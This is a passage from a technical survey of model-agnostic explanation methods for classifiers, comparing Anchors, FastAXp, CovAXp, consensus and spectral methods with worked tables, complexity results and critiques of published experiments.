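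Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) prove in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* that the two kinds of explanation determine each other. The irreducible sets that hit every contrastive explanation are the abductive explanations, and the reverse also holds. In our example, the irreducible sets that hit both {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, E} are again {A}, {C}, {B, D} and {D, E}. We can therefore use the same table to tell an applicant why the model rejected them and which changes would have led to a different result.

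The method fails if a row with another prediction has exactly the same values as the instance. That row's list of differing features is then empty, so no feature set can hit it. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can't cause this by itself, but binning can, because it may give different inputs the same values. Someone then has to resolve the conflict, for example by choosing finer bins.

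### One explanation is easy to find, but the smallest is hard

We can find one irreducible set by dropping features one at a time, as for any other abductive explanation. FastAXp, an algorithm by Marques-Silva and colleagues, does this by keeping a counter for each list of how many of its features are still in the set. To try dropping a feature, it subtracts 1 from the counter of every list that contains the feature. If a counter reaches zero, the feature has to stay, and the algorithm restores the counters. For m features and n rows, the running time is proportional to m × n, which is about the time needed to read the table. An earlier method needed time proportional to m² × n. Both run in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

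For row 9, trying to drop D first leaves {A, B, C, E}, while trying B or E before D leaves {A, C, D}.

Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always works. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove this using set covering, the NP-hard problem of covering every element with as few sets as possible from a given collection. We can turn any such problem into a table by making each element a row and each set a feature, and putting a feature on a row's list if its set contains that row's element. A smallest explanation then gives a smallest cover, so a fast method for finding smallest explanations would also solve set covering.

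There can also be too many explanations to list. Suppose a table has 40 features and the lists are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on up to {39, 40}. Each explanation takes one feature from each pair, so 20 rows plus the instance give 2²⁰ explanations, more than a million. There can never be more contrastive explanations than rows, however.

Real tables are usually easier than the worst case. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million rows, using the recorded classes as the predictions. On the slowest dataset, finding one irreducible set took 71.3 seconds and finding a smallest one took 66.8 seconds. These times exclude computing all the contrastive explanations beforehand, which took almost nine hours for the slowest dataset. FastAXp can skip that step and work directly from the unreduced lists.

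CovAXp, the newer algorithm from Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, looks for a short set of features but doesn't guarantee the shortest. It adds features one at a time, starting with those that appear on the most lists, and gives some extra weight to features whose values the instance shares with other rows of its own class. It rejects any feature that would make an earlier one redundant, and it backtracks when it gets stuck. For row 9, it starts with E and then D. It can't add A next, because every list that contains E also contains A or D, so E would become redundant. After backtracking, it returns {A, B, C, E}, one feature longer than the smallest explanation. The evidence for its speed is mainly experimental, since a backtracking search could in principle try very many combinations.

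### The rule that Anchors gave for row 9

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also trained a random forest on the nine rows and used Anchors to explain row 9, which returned the rule {A, B, E}. This rule leaves out C, so it also fits row 3, for which the forest predicts 0. They compared the Anchors rule with the rules from four table-based methods. MinAXp uses a solver to find a smallest set of features, and GreedyCF builds a rule step by step but may leave redundant features in it.

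| Method | Rule for row 9 | Rows it fits with prediction 1 | Rows it fits with prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | A, B, E | 8, 9 | 3 |
| MinAXp | A, C, D | 7, 9 | none |
| GreedyCF | A, B, C, D | 9 | none |
| FastAXp and CovAXp | A, B, C, E | 9 | none |

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues say the error occurs because Anchors uses only inputs with the same prediction as the instance, so it can't guarantee that its rules exclude inputs with other predictions. They add that Anchors, applied to the nine rows alone, would return rules such as "A = 1" or "E = 1", because these fit every row with prediction 1.

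The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues define actually counts a test input with a different prediction as 0, which lowers the rule's precision. Seldon's Alibi code does the same and also saves some of these inputs as counterexamples to show the user. In the nine-row table, "A = 1" fits seven rows, three of which have prediction 1, so its precision is 0.43. The precision of "E = 1" is 0.5. Anchors would reject both rules at a threshold of 0.95.

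Anchors can't guarantee that a rule excludes every row with another prediction, because its threshold allows exceptions and it tests rules on a random sample of inputs. In this case the threshold alone doesn't explain the exception. If Anchors built its test inputs from the nine rows in the usual way, it copied the values for A, B and E into randomly chosen rows. One time in nine it would choose row 3, which already has those values, so the input would be row 3 unchanged, with prediction 0. The precision of {A, B, E} is therefore at most 8/9, or 0.89. This is below the usual threshold, so Anchors probably accepted the rule because of an error in sampling or search.

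### The comparison on 35 datasets

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues then trained random forests on 35 public datasets, with 5 to 1,617 features, and chose ten instances from each. The fixed table for each dataset contained up to 10,000 training rows. They dropped 28 of the 350 instances because Anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory, leaving 322.

| | Anchors | GreedyCF | MinAXp | FastAXp | CovAXp |
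|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean precision on the table | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean share of same-class rows matched | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Mean share of other-class rows excluded | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean number of conditions | 4.16 | 4.54 | 2.36 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Longest rule | 54 | 33 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Mean time in seconds | 62.0 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

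The four table-based methods were guaranteed perfect precision because the experiment scored their rules on the same rows used to build them. Anchors built its rules from its own test inputs, which combine values from different rows. The scores therefore don't show which method's rules would be more precise on new inputs. A fairer test would score all the rules on rows that none of the methods had used.

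Anchors' average precision of 0.97 was above its default threshold of 0.95. But 256 of its 322 rules, about four in five, matched at least one row with a different prediction. Most anchors for boosted trees also had exceptions when checked with a solver.

In return, the anchors matched twice the share of same-class rows that the CovAXp rules did. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues measure fidelity to the model by accuracy, and Anchors scored 0.50 while CovAXp scored 0.46. Accuracy is an odd choice because it counts every same-class row outside the rule as an error, even though the rule makes no prediction for those rows.

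A few very long rules also raise the mean length of the anchors, so it may not reflect the typical rule. Anchors returned results for 34 datasets and gave shorter rules than CovAXp on 10 of them. On all ten, its rules were also shorter than the smallest exact rules, so they must have had exceptions.

CovAXp can also allow exceptions. When Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues let it stop after excluding 96 percent of the other-class rows, to match the average for Anchors, its rules were shorter than the anchors on 30 of the 34 datasets. But excluding 96 percent of the other-class rows doesn't ensure high precision. Suppose a table has 5,000 rows of each class, and a rule fits 13 percent of the same-class rows and 4 percent of the others. It fits 650 rows of the right class and 200 of the wrong one, so its precision is only 0.76.

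The time advantage is large, but the average time for Anchors is only a rough guide. The reported standard deviation is 207 seconds, while times between 0 and 600 seconds with a mean of 62 can't have a standard deviation above 183, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Anchors queries the model again for each explanation, whereas the other methods read previously recorded predictions from a table that can be reused for many explanations.

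### Exact explanations that contradict each other

Explanations that are exact on a table can still conflict outside it. In the nine-row table, every row with E = 0 has prediction 0, so {E = 0} is an abductive explanation for row 6. Likewise, {A = 1, C = 1, D = 1} is one for row 9. Both explanations apply to an input with A, C and D equal to 1 and E equal to 0, but they give opposite predictions. This conflict does not appear in the table because the table contains no such input.

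A method is coherent if its explanations of two different predictions never apply to the same input. Overlapping anchors for different predictions also violate coherence, but the definition of an anchor allows exceptions, while each of these two explanations is exact on its table.

A second problem in the same example is that at least one of the two explanations stops being valid if we query the model on the missing input and add the result to the table. A method is monotone if its explanations stay valid whenever the table gains rows. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe sample-based abductive explanations as "optimistic", since they assume that no missing row is an exception, and contrastive ones as "pessimistic". A contrastive explanation rests on a recorded row with a different prediction, which new rows can't remove. New rows can only show that changing fewer features would also have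 changed the prediction.

One example is a model with four yes-or-no features and therefore 16 possible inputs. When the table contains seven of those inputs, the abductive explanations for one instance are {1} and {2, 4}. When it contains all 16, {1} is no longer enough and has to become {1, 2}, while {2, 4} still holds. Both explanations were exact on the seven rows, and nothing in those rows showed which one would fail.

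Small tables therefore tend to give misleadingly short explanations. If the table contains only the instance, the empty set is a valid explanation. Each new row with a different prediction adds a requirement that the explanation include at least one feature on which that row differs from the instance, so the smallest explanation can grow but can't shrink. CovAXp's average explanation length of 2.48 reflects the size of the tables as well as the behavior of the random forests.

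Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that a better algorithm can't solve the problem of conflicting explanations. No method that works from tables can always return at least one explanation made up of the instance's own values, include no redundant features, and be coherent. Their proof needs only three rows:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
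|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

The only irreducible explanation for the first row is "feature 2 is 1", and the only one for the second row is "feature 1 is 1". Both apply to the missing input with two 1s, so a method that returns both is incoherent. To avoid the conflict, it would have to return nothing for one of the rows or add a redundant feature.

Amgoud and colleagues would accept redundant features. They argue that laws requiring explanations for people affected by AI decisions count against returning nothing, and that the need to avoid erroneous explanations counts against incoherence. They describe three coherent methods that run in polynomial time:

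- The trivial method returns all the features of the instance. Two different rows can never conflict, but the user learns nothing.
- The irrefutable method keeps a set of features only if it doesn't overlap with any set that the table supports for a different prediction.
- The surrogate method builds a decision tree that agrees with every row in the table, then explains the tree over the whole input space.

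The comparison uses the zoo data, which describe 101 animals by 16 features, and assumes a model that classifies all the animals correctly. The ordinary sample-based explanation for the antelope is "gives milk", and the one for the crow is "has feathers". An animal with both features would be a mammal according to one explanation and a bird according to the other. The irrefutable method avoids this conflict, but one of its irreducible explanations for the antelope has 14 of the 16 features. The surrogate method gives short, coherent explanations: "gives milk" for the antelope and "no milk, feathers" for the crow.

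The surrogate explanations are short because the tree gives a prediction, which may be wrong, for every input missing from the table. Many trees fit the same table, and an explanation that is exact for the chosen tree may be wrong for the model. In the example with 16 inputs, a tree built from the first seven rows tests only feature 1, so {1} is exact for the tree. It is not exact for the model, because three inputs in the full table share the instance's value for feature 1 but get the other prediction.

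Coherence also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will still hold when rows are added to the table. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the table contains only (0, 0) with prediction 0 and (0, 1) with prediction 1. The explanation "feature 2 is 0" is then irrefutable for the first row, but it fails if we add (1, 0), for which the model predicts 1.

### Explanations that no new row can break

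In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues adapt the consensus operation from logic to look for explanations that are monotone but not trivial. Suppose we have two rules, "if x is 0 and Γ₁ holds, predict c" and "if x is 1 and Γ₂ holds, predict c". Since x must be 0 or 1, we can drop it and conclude "if Γ₁ and Γ₂ both hold, predict c". For a feature with k possible values, we need k such rules, one for each value.

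The method starts by treating each recorded row as a rule that fixes all the features, then merges these rules wherever it can. The example has six of the eight possible inputs:

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Row 1 differs from row 5 in {x₁, x₃} and from row 6 in {x₁, x₂}, so the ordinary method gives the abductive explanations {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The consensus method merges rows 1 and 2 into "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0", and rows 1 and 4 into "x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0". For row 1 it therefore gives {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and the trivial set of all three features.

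The short explanation {x₁} doesn't appear because it covers four inputs, and one of them, (0, 1, 0), is missing from the table. If the model predicts 1 for that input, {x₁} is wrong. The explanation {x₂, x₃} covers only the inputs in rows 1 and 4, which both have prediction 0, so no new row can contradict it.

Mencía and colleagues prove that a sample-based explanation is certain to remain valid whatever new data is added if and only if every input it covers is already in the table with the same prediction. The model might give a missing input a different prediction. When no covered input is missing, the explanation holds for every possible input, so it is exact for the model. Two such explanations with different predictions can't overlap, because an input covered by both would need two predictions.

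To test a set of features, we count the rows that match the instance on those features and have its prediction. The set passes if this count equals the product of the numbers of possible values of the free features, which are those outside the set. For {x₁, x₂} in the six-row table, x₃ is free and has two possible values, and two rows match, so the set passes. For {x₁}, the product is 4 but only three rows match, so the set fails.

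Finding the smallest consensus explanation takes polynomial time, although finding the smallest ordinary one is NP-hard. If a consensus explanation leaves some features free, the table must contain a row that differs from the instance in all of them and agrees with it on the rest. We can therefore compare the instance with each row of the same class, take the features on which they agree as a candidate, and apply the counting test. There is at most one candidate per row, and checking them all takes time proportional to n² × m.

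### How many rows the guarantee needs

The drawback is the number of rows. A rule that leaves 5 yes-or-no features free covers 32 inputs, and the table must contain all of them. With 20 free features, the rule covers 1,048,576 inputs, so a three-condition explanation for a model with 23 yes-or-no features needs over a million recorded predictions. Anchors can accept a three-condition rule after 59 matching draws, but with a much weaker guarantee.

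Mencía and colleagues computed consensus explanations for three public datasets, treating the recorded classes as a model's predictions and removing duplicate rows:

| | Zoo | Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Rows | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Share of all possible inputs | 0.03% | 0.000005% | 100% |
| Consensus explanations per instance | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
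| Average size of the smallest | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Smallest for any instance | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average time per instance, seconds | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

In the zoo and chess data, the smallest explanations leave only one or two features free on average. For 16 of the 59 animals, the only consensus explanation is the whole row. Choosing different rows for the chess table would not help much, because 3,196 rows can cover all the combinations of at most 11 yes-or-no features, so every explanation must fix at least 25 features. Explanations for the car data are short because that table contains every possible input.

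In a second experiment, Mencía and colleagues used three complete tables (the car data and two with 64 rows each). They started with 5 percent of the rows and added the rest in random order. The smallest explanations became shorter as the tables grew, gradually in the 64-row tables but mostly near the end in the car data. The counting test may explain this difference, because when 90 percent of the rows are present, an explanation that covers 16 inputs has about a 20 percent chance of having all of them in the table, while one that covers several hundred has almost none.

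Ordinary sample-based explanations change in the other direction, since their smallest size can only grow as rows are added. The two minimum sizes become equal when the table is complete. Before then, the smallest exact explanation for the model itself must be at least as large as the smallest ordinary one and no larger than the smallest consensus one. For row 9 of the nine-row table, the smallest ordinary explanation is {A, C, D}, and the only consensus explanation apart from the whole row is {A, C, D, E}, which covers rows 7 and 9. The true minimum is therefore three or four features. For the antelope, the lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is at least 14, so the table barely narrows the range of possible sizes.

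The consensus method requires some rows that will never turn up in real data because they describe impossible inputs, such as an unmarried husband. Amgoud and colleagues suggest using constraints on the inputs to settle conflicts between explanations. This could help here too, but the result would be only as reliable as the constraints. Continuous features also limit the guarantee. Mencía and colleagues assume that these features are already sorted into bins, so one recorded row has to stand for every value in its bins. If the model's prediction changes inside a bin, even a consensus explanation can fail.

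Mencía and colleagues don't expect consensus explanations to replace shorter ones, and suggest using them as a check. A few black-box queries can support such a check by testing whether a feature belongs to every exact explanation. We change only that feature, trying each of its other possible values, and if any change alters the prediction, the feature is necessary. Testing 36 yes-or-no features takes 36 queries, one for each. In the nine-row example, rows 3 and 9 differ only in C and have different predictions, so C is necessary and {A, B, E}, the rule from Anchors, can't be exact.

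The test can't show which features we can leave out together. For the approved applicant in the earlier loan model, neither debt nor credit history is necessary, because changing either one alone doesn't affect the approval. But an exact explanation can't leave out both.

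## How hard is it to find the best feature set, and which methods come with proofs?

No known fast method finds the best feature set for every model and every instance, and theorems suggest that none exists. Anchors uses a heuristic search, so the rule it returns may be far from the best one. A few later methods have proofs of how close they come to the best set, but each simplifies the problem.

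We can state the problem in two ways:

- Given a size limit k, find the set of at most k features with the highest precision.
- Given a threshold τ, find the smallest set with a precision of at least τ.

Anchors maximizes coverage instead of minimizing the number of features. These goals are equivalent when every feature is binary and all inputs are equally likely, because a rule that fixes s features then covers a fraction 2⁻ˢ of inputs. Most of the theorems concern this case.

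### Why the search is hard

There are too many sets to try, and computing the precision of even one can mean counting a huge number of inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study the problem for Boolean circuits. These are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and are a special case of neural networks. The paper proves that deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches the threshold is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. "NP" corresponds to searching among the sets and "PP" to counting the inputs.

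Sampling avoids most of the counting. If we only need to distinguish a precision of at least τ from one below τ − 0.05, then by their formula 879 random test inputs are enough for at least a two-thirds chance of a correct answer. Using more inputs makes errors less likely.

Searching among sets is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. (P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Returning all d features already comes within a factor of d, so a fast method can't guarantee a much better result.

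Their proof encodes SAT in a model. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The model predicts 1 if the formula is true or if a long list of extra features all equal 1. In the instance to be explained, every feature equals 1. Fixing nearly all the extra features is one way to explain the prediction. A short explanation has to make the formula true instead, so finding one would solve the SAT problem.

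With decision trees, we can compute a rule's precision exactly by following the paths. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding the smallest set is still intractable for every threshold unless P = NP. If the user can choose the threshold, even finding a set with no unnecessary features is intractable, although finding one is easy when the explanation must hold without exception.

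In one of their examples, a model with three yes-or-no features predicts 1 unless exactly two of them equal 1, and the input to explain has all three equal to 1. Fixing all three features gives a precision of 1, and dropping any one of them lowers it to 0.5. With no features fixed, the precision is 0.625. At a threshold of 0.625, a search that drops one feature at a time therefore keeps all three, even though fixing none would also meet the threshold.

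Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, extends the result on approximation to trees, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish these two cases for a tree with n features:

- Some set of at most n^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features has a precision of even ε.

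With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, these would be a tree where 10 features give 75 percent precision and a tree where 9,989 features can't give 25 percent. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with n, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the gap.

All these results describe the worst case, and practical cases can be much easier. Arenas and colleagues solved some practical cases with SAT solvers and identified kinds of trees for which fast algorithms exist. Limiting the length of rules also makes the search smaller. With 20 features and at most 4 in a rule, there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 candidate sets, and a computer can try them all. With 352 features and at most 7 in a rule, there are more than 100 trillion candidate sets.

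### A black-box method that may fail on some instances

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid the hardness results by proving a weaker guarantee. They assume yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs. For a randomly chosen instance, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a set with precision at least 1 − ε. They also bound the size of the set in terms of ε, δ and the size of the smallest exact explanation, averaged over all inputs. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

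The algorithm may therefore fail on a fraction δ of instances. It also isn't guaranteed to return the smallest set for a particular instance. If one instance has a one-feature explanation but most other instances need ten features, the algorithm may return a much larger set for that instance.

Like a greedy version of Anchors, the algorithm adds one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature that, once fixed, most reduces noise sensitivity, whereas greedy Anchors picks the one that most raises precision. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the prediction changes when we redraw each feature at random with some small probability.

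Suppose a model approves a payment if the card and the shop are both domestic or both foreign, and ignores 18 other features. Neither the card nor the shop raises precision on its own, so a greedy search for precision may add all 18 irrelevant features. If we instead redraw each feature with probability 0.2, the prediction changes 18 percent of the time. Fixing either the card or the shop lowers this to 10 percent, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 18 percent. The algorithm therefore picks one of the two relevant features first, and then the other.

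After a set number of steps, the algorithm tests the feature set's precision on random inputs and returns nothing if it is too low. In effect, the algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree. This also makes the explanations coherent, as long as the algorithm makes the same choices each time, because any two different paths in a tree require different values for some feature.

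The bound on size is too loose to be useful. If we multiply out the steps of the proof, the bound grows with roughly the 30th power of 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 that factor is about 10³⁹, so a method that returned every feature would also satisfy the bound. The algorithm may return much smaller sets than the bound allows, but Blanc and colleagues report no experiments.

Real inputs also aren't equally likely, as the proof assumes, and this weakens the guarantee about instances as well as the one about precision. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs, and δ = 0.05 allows the algorithm to fail on about 52,000 of them. A lender's 10,000 real applicants could all be among those. Blanc and colleagues list the assumptions about features and distribution as their main limitation. They don't think these assumptions are inherently necessary, but their analysis relies on an earlier result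 about decision trees that requires them.

### Explanation as learning a rule

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, consider that algorithm too slow to apply and turn the task into a standard problem in machine learning:

1. Draw m inputs from the distribution D and record the model's predictions.
2. Consider every rule with at most k conditions, all true of the instance. Each rule predicts the instance's class for inputs that satisfy it and the other class for all other inputs.
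3. Return the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

D can be any distribution, including real records. The loss of a rule is the probability that it makes a mistake on an input from D. For one rule, the chance that the loss on the sample is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). For M rules, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. If we want this chance to be at most δ, we need

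m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2M/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample then has a true loss within ε of the best rule's. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

For 20 features and rules of at most 4 features, there are M = 6,196 possible rules. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,485 labelled inputs. Koriche and colleagues use the simpler but larger count dᵏ, which is 160,000 here and raises the sample to 3,135 inputs. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the requirement from 2,485 to 9,937, but adding more rules has little effect. With 60 features and rules of at most 5, there are about 6 million rules, and 3,859 inputs are enough for ε = 0.1. The same sample can be reused for other instances.

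The weakness of this guarantee is that it applies to a rule's loss but not its precision. Suppose a model approves almost nobody, and a rule for one approved applicant covers 5 percent of inputs. If the model rejects nearly everyone the rule covers, the rule's precision is close to 0. But the rule matches the model on most of the other 95 percent, so its loss is only about 0.05.

Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound the precision for every instance. They instead state a theorem that the precision error (1 minus the precision), averaged over instances, is at most the smallest loss plus ε. This bound fails in a small example. Suppose a model predicts 1 only when its three yes-or-no features all have the same value, the eight inputs are equally likely, and rules can have at most two conditions. The smallest loss is 0.25 for every instance. For the six inputs with prediction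 0, the best rule is the empty one, with a precision error of 0.25. For the other two, the best rule fixes two features and has a precision error of 0.5. The average is 0.3125, which is more than 0.25. The proof averages over instances as if they all shared one rule, but each instance gets its own. This mistake doesn't affect the sample sizes above, which concern only the loss.

We can get a guarantee about precision for one instance by drawing a separate sample under each rule. Finding a rule whose precision is within 0.1 of the best takes 2,485 queries for each of the 6,196 rules, or about 15.4 million in total. That is feasible for a small model but not for a large language model.

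### The 25 benchmarks

Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, so Koriche and colleagues used a constraint solver. They trained a neural network on each of 25 public datasets, sorted every attribute into three bins, and turned the bins into yes-or-no features, with an average of 60 per dataset. They then explained 100 instances per dataset. With at most five features per rule and 1,000 samples, the average precision error was below 20 percent on 20 datasets and below 10 percent on 9 of those. It was lower than that of Anchors on all 25:

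| Dataset | Learned rule: precision error | Anchors: precision error | Solver time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Compas | 0.09 | 0.59 | 60.0 |
| Credit approval | 0.12 | 0.97 | 60.0 |
| Adult census | 0.19 | 0.44 | 60.1 |
| Nomao | 0.22 | 0.30 | 60.1 |
| Dermatology | 0.58 | 0.75 | 60.0 |
| Primary tumor | 0.66 | 0.96 | 60.0 |

The PAC guarantee applies only if the solver finds the best rule on the sample. The solver had a 60-second limit, and its average time reached that limit on 15 of the 25 datasets. On those datasets, it usually returned the best rule it had found, without proving that no better one existed. The guarantee was also weak where it applied, since with 60 features, 1,000 samples only ensure a loss within about 0.2 of the best, at δ = 0.05.

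The comparison doesn't show how Anchors would do in normal use, because Koriche and colleagues measured precision on random strings of 0s and 1s. If an attribute has three bins, only 3 of the 8 possible strings put its value in exactly one bin, so almost none of the test inputs could describe a real case. They also report that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a different class than the model's prediction, which contradicts the definition of an anchor. This suggests a fault in how they set up or ran the software, and it explains errors as high as 0.97. They give the default tolerance and precision as 99 and 99.5 percent, which doesn't match the settings in the 2018 paper.

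### Averaging over all instances

A different way to make the problem easier is to explain the model as a whole. The task is then to find one set of features K that works well on average, even if it works badly for some instances. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure this by global relevance:

rel(K) = P(f(x) = f(z)), with x drawn from D and z drawn from D given that z and x agree on K

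This is the precision of K averaged over all instances. K contains features without their values, so it might show that income and debt largely determine a lender's decisions, but not which incomes lead to approval.

In the earlier loan model, which approves applicants with high income and either no debt or a long credit history, equally likely inputs give these values:

| Features in K | Global relevance |
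|---|---|
| None | 0.531 |
| Debt, or history | 0.563 |
| Debt and history | 0.625 |
| Income | 0.813 |
| Income and debt, or income and history | 0.875 |
| All three | 1 |

Adding a feature can lower the precision for one instance, but it never lowers global relevance, because on average the gains in precision always at least offset the losses. For example, fixing income lowers the precision for the rejected applicant with high income, but raises it from 0.625 to 1 for the four applicants with low income and from 0.375 to 0.75 for the three whom the model approves.

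Bassan and colleagues prove this property. It means that if we take D from a fixed dataset, we can start with all the features, drop them one at a time, and end with a set that has no unnecessary features. This takes polynomial time for any black-box model, while the same task for a single instance is NP-hard.

When the features are independent, global relevance is also supermodular, meaning a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the loan model, credit history adds 0.031 on its own, 0.063 after income, and 0.125 after income and debt. Bassan and colleagues use supermodularity to approximate the smallest set to within a constant factor on a fixed dataset. They also prove that no such approximation is possible for single instances. Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset with many features covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a feature set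 that works on the dataset may not describe the model.

### The spectral method

Koriche and Bounia therefore let D give every possible input a nonzero probability, but they assume that the features are independent. They also assume two classes, coded as 1 and −1, and features with a limited number of values. Under these assumptions, they can write the model as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on only some of the features. The weights are called Fourier coefficients. If W(K) is the sum of the squared coefficients of all functions that use only features in K, then

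rel(K) = (1 + W(K)) / 2

For equally likely yes-or-no features, also coded as 1 and −1, each set of features has one coefficient, which is the average of the prediction multiplied by the values of those features. In the loan model, the coefficient for income is 0.75, and the other seven are all 0.25 or −0.25. For K = {income}, we add the squared coefficients for income and the empty set, 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The relevance is therefore (1 + 0.625)/2 = 0.8125, as in the table.

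The formula turns the search for features into a search for large coefficients, which has three steps:

1. Estimate the total squared weight of whole groups of coefficients, discard the groups with little weight, and split the rest until only single coefficients remain.
2. Keep only the features that contribute enough to these coefficients.
3. Try every set of at most k remaining features and return the one with the largest W(K).

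With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the result is within ε of the best possible for k features. The running time grows quickly with k but only polynomially with the number of features.

The method needs a very large number of queries. For 20 yes-or-no features, k = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives about 150 trillion. Only 1,048,576 different inputs exist in this case, so running the model on all of them would take far fewer queries and give every relevance exactly.

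In their experiments, Koriche and Bounia used 100 times fewer samples than the proof requires and set ε to 0.35. This is a loose target, because 1 minus the relevance can never exceed 0.5. They compared the method with a greedy search on neural networks for nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features:

| | Spectral method | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the best set | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
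| Largest shortfall in relevance | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Same answer in all six runs | 45 of 45 settings | 24 of 45 settings |
| Time for one run with k = 5 | 4 to 41 minutes | under a second |

The spectral method is more accurate and more stable, but the greedy search was always close on these datasets. Koriche and Bounia found the true best sets by going through all the inputs, so these problems were small enough to solve without either method. That is impossible with about 60 features, and a run took several hours. At that size, no feature contributed enough to pass step 2, and the guarantee held only because ε was larger than any possible improvement over the empty set.

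The spectral method's advantage over greedy search is clearer for models in which some features matter only in combination. Koriche and Bounia built a model where one feature is useful alone and several others are useful only together. When at least two features had to work together, the greedy search picked the single feature and usually stopped there, with a relevance of 0.75 in 28 of 30 runs. The spectral method found the complete set in every run, with a relevance of 1.

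Real features are rarely independent, so assuming independence can count impossible cases toward a feature set's relevance. In one published explanation, for the compas data on criminal defendants, the best set of three features is whether the person is over 31, has more than two prior offenses, and is under 25. Nobody is both over 31 and under 25, but the relevance calculation includes such people. Koriche and Bounia consider independence reasonable for many tables, but they list dependent features as an open problem.

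## Do anchors help people predict what a model will do?

Anchors help people recognize which cases they can predict, but researchers haven't shown that anchors make people better at predicting a model's behavior overall. Researchers usually test this by showing people some explanations, giving them new inputs, and asking what the model will output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term "simulatability" for how well people predict these outputs.

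Ribeiro and colleagues let people answer "I don't know" and measured how often they were right when they made a prediction, called human precision, and the share of cases in which they made a prediction. Someone who makes predictions for 40 cases out of 100 and gets 38 right has a human precision of 95 percent, the same as someone who makes predictions for all 100 and gets 95 right.

### Simulated readers

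Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers before testing real people. They explained every record in the validation set and applied each explanation to all the test records. The simulated anchor reader predicts only when the rule applies. It is less clear when a reader would apply the weights in a LIME explanation, so they simulated two kinds of LIME reader. One applies the weights to every record. The other predicts only when the weighted sum gives a probability above a cutoff, which they tuned until this reader was as precise as the anchor reader.

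| Data | Model | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME, all records | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
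| Recidivism | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

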